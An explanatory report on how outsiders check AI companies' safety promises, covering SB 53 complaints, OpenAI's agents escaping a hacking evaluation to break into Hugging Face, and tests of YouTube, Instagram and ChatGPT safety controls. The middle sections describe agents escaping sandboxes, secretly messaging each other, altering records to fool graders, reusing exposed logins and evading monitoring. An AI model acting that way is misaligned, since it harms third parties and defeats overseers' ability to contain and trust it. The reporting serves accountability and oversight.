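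Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence about autonomy was mixed. The model kept up long, complicated attacks in simulated computer networks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government found that it was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular tested it on multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges. OpenAI also had no evidence that the model was inclined to escape or to sabotage research.

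OpenAI could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, so it assumed the model had it. It could not firmly rule out long-range autonomy either, but it assumed the model lacked that ability until someone showed otherwise. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own version of the rule.

The complaint rested on evidence that OpenAI itself had published: the rule, the model's rating, the weaknesses of its monitoring and the note about ambiguous wording. If OpenAI had left out the last two, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. Outsiders who work from company documents are therefore most likely to catch the companies that write most frankly.

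In July 2026 two newer OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Johnston told Nolan that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. The incident makes OpenAI's February defence much harder to use for its later models, but it doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier.

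### What the law can do about it

Before SB 53, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked its reputation. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the act's requirement that companies "comply with" the frameworks they publish, which lets the state enforce a company's own policy. The Midas Project therefore did not have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex had hurt anyone, or even that it was dangerous.

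According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The amount depends on how serious the violation is. The act's good-faith exemption covers what a company says about its compliance but does not obviously cover the failure to comply, so a company that honestly misreads its own policy might still be penalized.

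The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, about 0.00014% of OpenAI's value, which Gallagher gives as $730 billion. For a person with $100,000, the same share would be 14 cents. A finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably hurt it more through lost trust than through fines, but the attorney general would first have to bring a case.

Legislators weakened several parts of the bill that would have helped outsiders check on companies. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed public access to companies' assessments of the models they use internally, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors. An earlier version would have required yearly audits by outside firms from 2030, as an analysis for the California Assembly shows, but the final act does not.

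A representative of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the complaint. The following week, Bonta said that the office was adding to its expertise through a new AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

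By early December 2026, ten months after the complaint, neither the attorney general nor a court appears to have announced a decision on it. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still be relevant to that case.

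The attorney general's silence could mean that the office looked into the complaint and found nothing wrong, is still investigating, or never opened a case. OpenAI and the Midas Project can go on disagreeing about whether the company complied, and other companies have no ruling that shows how closely they must follow their own documents.

### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, which requires less interpretation than the first. In May OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework, a new document meant to satisfy SB 53. Under the framework, the company would assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier would have its own safeguards.

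Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the next three major releases included no tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counts this as at least three violations, and three would cost OpenAI $3 million at the maximum penalty.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. OpenAI had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

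This is a good answer for the dangers that both documents cover. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had just illustrated. The older tests therefore can't substitute for all the missing tiers.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the public system cards, but not whether OpenAI assigned them privately. SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring the report on each new model to summarise the company's risk assessments. If OpenAI did assess the models for loss of control, it would have to explain why its reports left out the results.

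### Google, xAI and Anthropic

The Midas Project has also found fault with three of OpenAI's competitors. Gallagher describes each case and what the companies said in their defence.

Google's framework commits it to running new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that the earlier ones applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. Google later added that it had run further evaluations and that these had confirmed the launch was safe.

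The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate safety report for it. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that people had used that model for seven days before Google published a report on it. That is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Neither do the two test scores, because a mode that spends longer on each problem can score higher without a new model.

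The Midas Project may not need to know which model was running, because Google's commitment depends on how much performance improves, and an increase this large looks material whatever caused it. Google says it did the evaluations, but the public can see only that a document is missing and can't tell whether the work was done. The same is true of the zeros for guarding model weights.

xAI set itself a numerical limit. In August 2025 the company published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a computer by itself, as coding models do.

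Because the rule included a number, anyone could see the conflict, and xAI had to defend itself by arguing about which models the rule covered. If the framework made no exception for coding models, xAI in effect added one after the release. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. This may mean that xAI had started to take its limit seriously, or that it had trained the model to do well on one test. The limit was lenient, since a model could lie almost half the time and pass.

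In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company had supported SB 53, but shortly before the act took effect it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the new legal duty. Gallagher calls this document much thinner because it defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. An outsider who caught Anthropic breaking the stricter policy might therefore find that the law enforced only the weaker framework.

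In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the stricter policy's pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which was that the policy put great pressure on staff to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because the opposite finding could have forced a very costly slowdown. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure.

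These answers address the charge of weakening the policy, but Gallagher quotes no explanation of why the company keeps two documents. One possible reason is legal caution. If every published promise becomes enforceable, a company that wants to announce ambitious goals has a motive to put them in a document the law does not cover. That could be better than having no ambitious goals, but users need to know which document a company's assurances come from.

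### Rules that their authors can rewrite

An AI company can change its safety framework whenever it likes, unlike a village official in India, who cannot change the legal minimum wage before the auditors arrive. If a company has ten rules and breaks two, an outsider would find that it kept 80% of them. If the company then deletes those two rules and carries on as before, the figure rises to 100%, although nobody is safer.

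SB 53 does little to prevent this. Companies must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and how they reduce the risks, but the act does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are enough. Johnston told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Companies must also publish their reasons for any material change, so outsiders can see when a company has dropped a promise, but they can't make the company restore it.

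If OpenAI broke the framework in force in February 2026, clearer wording in a later version should not excuse the breach. But under the new wording, the company can release another model in the same way and comply. The Midas Project could be right about GPT-5.3-Codex and still end up with a narrower rule than the one it tried to defend.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped one of their most important promises, which was to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger line, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement ready.

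Stricter enforcement could even make this worse. If watchdog groups and prosecutors pursue only broken promises, they reward companies for promising less. Vague promises are already much safer for a company than precise ones, which are easy to check and can lead to a penalty under SB 53 if broken. xAI exposed itself to criticism by naming a number, whereas a company that promised only to "consider honesty carefully" would have given the Midas Project nothing to measure.

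There are good reasons to let companies revise their frameworks. A threshold written for the models of 2023 may be useless for those of 2026, and a company that has found a better safeguard should be free to adopt it. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is better for not specifying technical details, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good standards. Karnofsky also points out that if triggering a rule would severely hurt a company, the people running the tests have a reason to look less hard.

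Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical rules, but thinks the companies shouldn't either. In financial accounting, an independent body sets the standards and a government regulator oversees it, so a business cannot choose the rules for its own accounts. Professional auditors of AI companies would need similar independent standards, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its thinner framework would probably find that it had complied. OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

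Until someone else sets the standards, outsiders can compare the frameworks with each other and with earlier versions. The Midas Project tracks changes to companies' policies on a public website, Watchtower, and the Index panel can lower a company's grade for weakening a promise even if the company keeps the weaker promise. Both methods detect rewritten rules, which a check against the current version alone would miss.

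## The Hugging Face intrusion and the response of public authorities

The Midas Project based its complaints about OpenAI on documents that the company had chosen to publish. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, evidence about OpenAI's conduct came from Hugging Face instead.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks because it wanted to know the limits of the models' abilities. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and were not supposed to have open access to the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, and that nobody at the company had intended the attack.

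### Who knew what, and when

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into some of its internal databases, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company did not know which model was responsible. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by the time OpenAI noticed, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates for OpenAI's side of the events.

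| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down | OpenAI's incident responders |
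| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not whose models did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the attack affected its data | Neither company knows of the link |
| 19 July | A third alert points to unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's incident responders |
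| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI's staff or tools had detected trouble three times before the break-in, so the company's main failure was in how it followed up. On 27 June the responders correctly concluded that agents were using an internal service to pass messages and reach other machines, but decided that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July they removed the agents' access, fixed the flaw they had found and reported it to the software's maker. A day after the tests resumed, the agents got back on the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI says that its incident response leaders did not realise at the time how significant the messages were. It concedes that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

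The attack could be linked to OpenAI because both companies had kept records. OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files that its agents had stored on an outside account, and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the logins while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet after that, though it may well have gone public anyway. But if Hugging Face had kept poor records, everyone else would have had to rely on OpenAI to notice the attack and admit to it.

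Hugging Face's records also let outsiders see in unusual detail what an unreleased model had done. Its timeline, published on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 actions over five days, more than 7,600 of them on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's Office later alleged in a lawsuit that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report better supports the first account for 19 July, when OpenAI's own tool raised the alert. But it shows that at least one team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission almost two months earlier, so when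 OpenAI "knew" depends on whether that team's knowledge counts as the company's.

### How many other incidents there were

On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used exposed logins on other services in a "small number of cases". These included four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face attack and a few more in other tests. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the break-in.

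By November, OpenAI had admitted to California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. This can be consistent with the July update, because an agent can escape its limits without logging in to anyone's account, but few readers of that update would have guessed a number so high. The complaint also describes later discoveries, including access to foreign government databases that held health information.

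The day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed such escapes. In Anthropic's case, a researcher had challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system, and the model did so and then found a way to reach the wider internet. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers had reported nothing similar. Outsiders cannot tell whether these companies' models stayed contained, or whether the companies missed the escapes or kept quiet about them.

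### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

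According to KQED, the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported because the act covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. A developer therefore may not have to report that its AI system broke into another company and took private data. KQED also reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The act's wording leaves slightly more room for argument. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This part of the definition excludes evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI found that some of the models had tried to alter their records to fool the automatic graders, though there was little sign that they had tried to fool people. A prosecutor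 might argue that this was reportable, but the case would be difficult.

A broader definition alone would not have helped much. If the 15-day deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI discovered the link, its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. A report on the problem found on 5 July would have been due on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Only a report on the agents seen around 26 May, due by about 10 June, would have reached the state well before the attack, assuming the team that saw them would have recognised a reportable incident.

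Even then, the report would have gone to the state, not to the public or Hugging Face. California requires companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED found no similar public disclosure rule for developers whose models do the hacking. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but that the work isn't finished. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill of Wiener's and signed SB 53 only after legislators softened it.

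A bill in Congress has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a powerful model. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that developers would have to report a loss of control only if it happened outside "structured testing". This rule leaves out the attack that the bill's sponsors cited, perhaps because the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack.

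### The dispute over the "Critical" level

Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough.

Nolan describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target.

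Several critics thought the models behind the attack had met this standard. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said a plain reading of the framework supported this view, because the system had worked alone for a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it was reviewing the incident.

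Johnston also noted that OpenAI could disagree, because the framework refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough. A stricter reader might require the models to take control of the core of an operating system. OpenAI's later report shows that agents did this to one of the company's own machines on 19 July. But they adapted a flaw that was already public, so even this would not clearly meet that standard.

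The other route to a Critical rating seems closer to what happened. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could successfully attack "hardened production environments", which sounds much like a well-defended target. But the agents began with logins that people had left exposed online, which makes the defences look weaker. The critics' reading is reasonable, but the framework's wording doesn't settle whether it is correct.

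On 25 July OpenAI nonetheless halted all training and use of the research prototype behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. The company had never planned to release the prototype, and GPT-5.6 Sol had played a smaller part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report contains no risk rating for the prototype. Within weeks OpenAI said that another model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on Astra until better security was in place. OpenAI was therefore prepared to apply the rule to a later model, but it did not answer the critics' question about the prototype.

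### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

The states first responded jointly on 3 August, when 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), relied largely on press reports, OpenAI's announcements and Hugging Face's account.

They asked OpenAI to preserve records of the attack, of any earlier intrusions by its models, and of staff complaints about safeguards. A court could penalise the company if it destroyed the records and a lawsuit followed. They also demanded that OpenAI not punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct. This may help later investigators, because much of the evidence about who ignored which warning exists only inside the company.

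Finally, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it had the tests under control. Calvin had made a similar point to KQED by comparing OpenAI with a salad company that withdrew its lettuce while officials investigated an outbreak of illness. OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. A lasting ban would carry a risk, because a developer that doesn't test a model's hacking ability may release it without knowing which safeguards it needs. The attorneys general allowed for this by asking for a halt only until OpenAI could test safely.

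Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, who led the group, accused OpenAI of playing down the attack and being vague about it in public (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented" the day after finding the link, so it had not played everything down. The complaint about vagueness looks stronger now that the figure of 80 is known.

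Alabama, one of the 15 states, then opened its own investigation. On 24 August its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena for documents under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). These laws can apply if a company tells customers that it has safeguards and doesn't use them, even though the laws were not written with AI safety in mind.

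California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. California had an advantage over the other states because OpenAI had needed clearance from Bonta and other officials to restructure as a for-profit company in 2025. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) cites a September POLITICO report for this account and for Bonta's remark that the attorney general's office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

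If OpenAI broke one of these commitments, California might be able to enforce the agreement without showing that the company had broken a consumer law. This could matter because the attack was not reportable under SB 53. It is less clear whether the committee's duty covered the model that caused most of the damage, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, and his office said it was also watching whether the wider industry was complying with state law (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The company allegedly refused to give details of all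 the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, even a state with subpoena power had not obtained a full list of incidents.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Much of the case concerns the difference between what OpenAI promised and what it did. The state alleges that the company told the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The state wants penalties and a court order to make the company change its practices.

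OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The company says it takes the problem seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint of unfairness has some merit, since a developer that hid its escapes might not have been sued, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

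Reports also emerged at the end of September that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

| Authority | Action in 2026 | Public result by early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa | Letter on 3 August | Alabama's separate investigation; no joint findings apparent |
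| Alabama | Subpoena announced on 24 August | No findings apparent |
| California | Investigation announced in September, subpoena on 30 September, lawsuit on 16 November | OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control; no ruling apparent |
| Federal Trade Commission | Investigation reported at the end of September | No findings apparent |

California's inquiry has produced the most information. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI's answers to the attorney general's office, and the public learned of it from the lawsuit. But so far none of the authorities appears to have won a penalty or court order over the attack.

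### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI cut off most of the test environment's outside connections on 20 July. In the longer term, it plans to add several independent barriers around risky tests, so that one unknown flaw should no longer be enough to let a model out. It also plans to train its models more heavily against cheating and unauthorised access.

The tests had been part of the problem. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages to one another. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they kept looking for another way, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour.

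OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluations. The monitoring had focused on staff using models to write code. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts go to people on call day and night. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate when it already knew what to look for. More alerts would also have helped little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June. The new rule on pausing is more promising, because responders now need a reason to let a suspicious test continue. OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered an alert, and on clearer rules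 about who can order a halt.

These changes slowed OpenAI down. In August it said it would develop models more slowly while it rebuilt its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal. It also described "great cost and delays to frontier research", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computers or accessing confidential information. It also called for stronger security throughout development. These rules would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened.

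Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra rules could protect OpenAI from competition. A new rival may struggle to pay for the additional safety staff, monitoring software and review committees that a large company can afford. OpenAI had made much the same argument in 2025, when it warned Newsom that start-ups often could not absorb the costs of regulation. Kimura also thought the safeguards might be necessary, whatever OpenAI's motives.

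The objection is weaker while SB 53's main duties apply only above its revenue threshold, since most start-ups fall below it. It would be stronger if California lowered the threshold, or if a rival grew past it and had to pay for a monitoring system that OpenAI had already built. The proposals Quiroz-Gutierrez describes would require developers to monitor their models more closely, but not to tell the public what they found.

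## Users testing whether promised safety controls work

The evidence about OpenAI's escaped agents came from records that ordinary users never see, but some promises are easier to check. When a company announces a button, a filter or an alert, anyone with an account can try it and record what happens. Campaigners and academics have tested such controls on YouTube, Instagram and ChatGPT, and each time the company disputed the results.

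### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube gives viewers several buttons for rejecting the videos it recommends to them. In a study published in 2022, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested whether those buttons worked. The study used data donation, in which people let researchers record what an online service shows them. Volunteers installed a browser extension for this purpose (Engadget, *YouTube's 'dislike' barely works, according to new study on recommendations*).

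The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 22,722 volunteers took part between December 2021 and June 2022. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of YouTube's own feedback signals, such as "Dislike". In the fifth group the button did nothing, and the sixth group did not get the button.

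The button that did nothing was important because people's recommendations change even when they don't use the controls. Mozilla found that videos similar to a rejected one became rarer over time. A viewer who pressed "Dislike" and saw fewer horror clips a month later might credit "Dislike" for a change that would have happened anyway.

Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a pair a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants at Exeter University judged 44,434 of the 163 million pairs, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements estimated the rest. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that about 2.3% of pairs were bad recommendations for volunteers whose button did nothing. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each of YouTube's controls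 prevented.

| Control | Where viewers find it | Bad recommendations prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't recommend channel | Menu beside a recommendation | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | History page | 29% |
| Dislike | Video player | 12% |
| Not interested | Menu beside a recommendation | 11% |

If these shares apply to the 2.3% rate, "Don't recommend channel" would cut bad recommendations from 23 per thousand to 13, and "Dislike" would cut them to 20. This is only a rough guide, because Mozilla compared the buttons using the pairs that people had judged, and most of those were not a random sample.

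YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers (9to5Google). This is a fair answer for the weaker buttons, since someone who dislikes one horror clip may still want others. Mozilla accepts that pressing a button once perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole subject.

That answer is a poor one for "Don't recommend channel", which sounds like a plain instruction. Among volunteers whose button did nothing, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected video's channel. Among those whose button sent the instruction, about 0.1% did, though a viewer would expect none. Some of these volunteers may have returned to the channel on their own, giving YouTube a reason to recommend it again, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

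### Instagram's tools for teenagers

In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram, with private profiles, limits on who can message teens, and filters for offensive words. It told parents the accounts would give them "peace of mind". A year later, several child-safety groups published Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), which tested that claim.

Arturo Béjar ran the tests with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research project at New York University and Northeastern University. He had led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and later became a whistleblower. The researchers started from Meta's list of 53 safety announcements. They left out four that were not mainly about safety and two that they could not test without uploading harmful material.

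For each of the other 47, they wrote a realistic scenario and acted it out with test accounts for a teenager, a parent or a stranger. They ran the tests on iPhones in March 2025 and again in June and July, noted the software versions and recorded the screens. Then they graded each tool:

- **Red:** the tool was gone, or someone could get round it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort.
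- **Yellow:** the tool worked as described but had a serious limitation, for example because users had to find it and switch it on.
- **Green:** the tool worked, was on by default, prevented harm instead of just reducing it, and made Instagram safer for the wider community.

Thirty tools got red, nine yellow and eight green. Fairplay's headline figure is that only 17% of the tools worked as advertised with no limitations. But under the grading rules, the yellow tools also did what Meta had described. Counting green and yellow together, about 17 of the 47 tools, or 36%, worked as described, which is still poor but about twice the headline figure.

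The red grade also covers quite different failures. Nine of the tools never appeared during the tests. One was "Take a Break", which was supposed to remind people to stop after long periods of scrolling. The testers watched short videos for up to 75 minutes without seeing a reminder and could not find the feature in the settings. Most of the other red tools existed but were easy to evade. Unlike a missing tool, a filter that is easy to evade may still protect teenagers who aren't trying to evade it.

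Meta called the findings erroneous and misleading, according to tech360.tv's *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says*. The grades are open to argument, but some of the failures are much harder to dispute. In March 2025 an adult's test account could message a teenager who did not follow it, although Meta had said this was impossible. Meta seems to have fixed the fault before the later tests, but the researchers saw no sign that it had blocked the adult accounts or deleted the conversations the fault had allowed.

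Fairplay says that the tests do not measure how often teenagers come to harm. If an adult account can reach one test teenager, the safety control has a gap, but the test does not show how many adults have used that gap.

### Parental alerts and crisis advice in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17 that includes extra help with studying and limits on how much the chatbot behaves like a friend. Parents who link their account to their child's can also receive alerts about conversations that suggest serious danger.

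Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, was already testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI made the announcement. The nonprofit repeated many of the tests afterwards, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated the chatbot an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep them off it until the protections worked.

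Before the crisis tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of 390 prompts about mental health called for a crisis resource. Deciding beforehand stops testers from changing the standard once they have seen the answers.

| What ChatGPT's response included | Before teen mode | After teen mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
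| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT fell well short of the tester's 95% standard in both periods. The evidence that teen mode made things worse is less certain. The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six responses out of 201, which could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines, about 20 responses, is harder to attribute to chance. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so teen mode may not be the cause. Mozilla avoided this problem by running all its groups at the same time.

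Results also varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. On depression, the share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while on drug use it rose from 4% to 58%. The psychiatrists and other clinicians who reviewed the answers thought much of the advice itself was sound. ChatGPT generally refused to explain methods of self-harm or to help hide an eating disorder.

OpenAI replied that its own, larger dataset showed more hotline information reaching under-18s during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both sides could be right, because the number of hotlines displayed can rise when more teenagers bring up a crisis or when ChatGPT offers help to people who don't need it. The testers saw ChatGPT suggest a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which the experts thought needed one. OpenAI's data has the advantage of covering real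 conversations, but outsiders would need to know how often a hotline appeared when a teenager needed it.

In the disputed test of parental alerts, the testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four teenagers in trouble. One asked for a suicide plan, one wanted to cut deeper, and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from a few minutes to an hour and were explicit about the danger almost from the start. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but no alert arrived.

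Two other accounts, which the testers had used for weeks, did produce alerts, two each. Before the launch, one received 541 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, and its alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, the other received 251 such prompts, and both its alerts came within the hour. Common Sense Media inferred that the alerts depend on a history of troubling conversations, so a teenager's first cry for help could trigger no alert.

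After reading a draft of the findings, OpenAI offered the alternative explanation that linked accounts need about three hours before alerts can work. It later added this to a help page. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI said "the bulk" of the testing may have finished before the controls were active.

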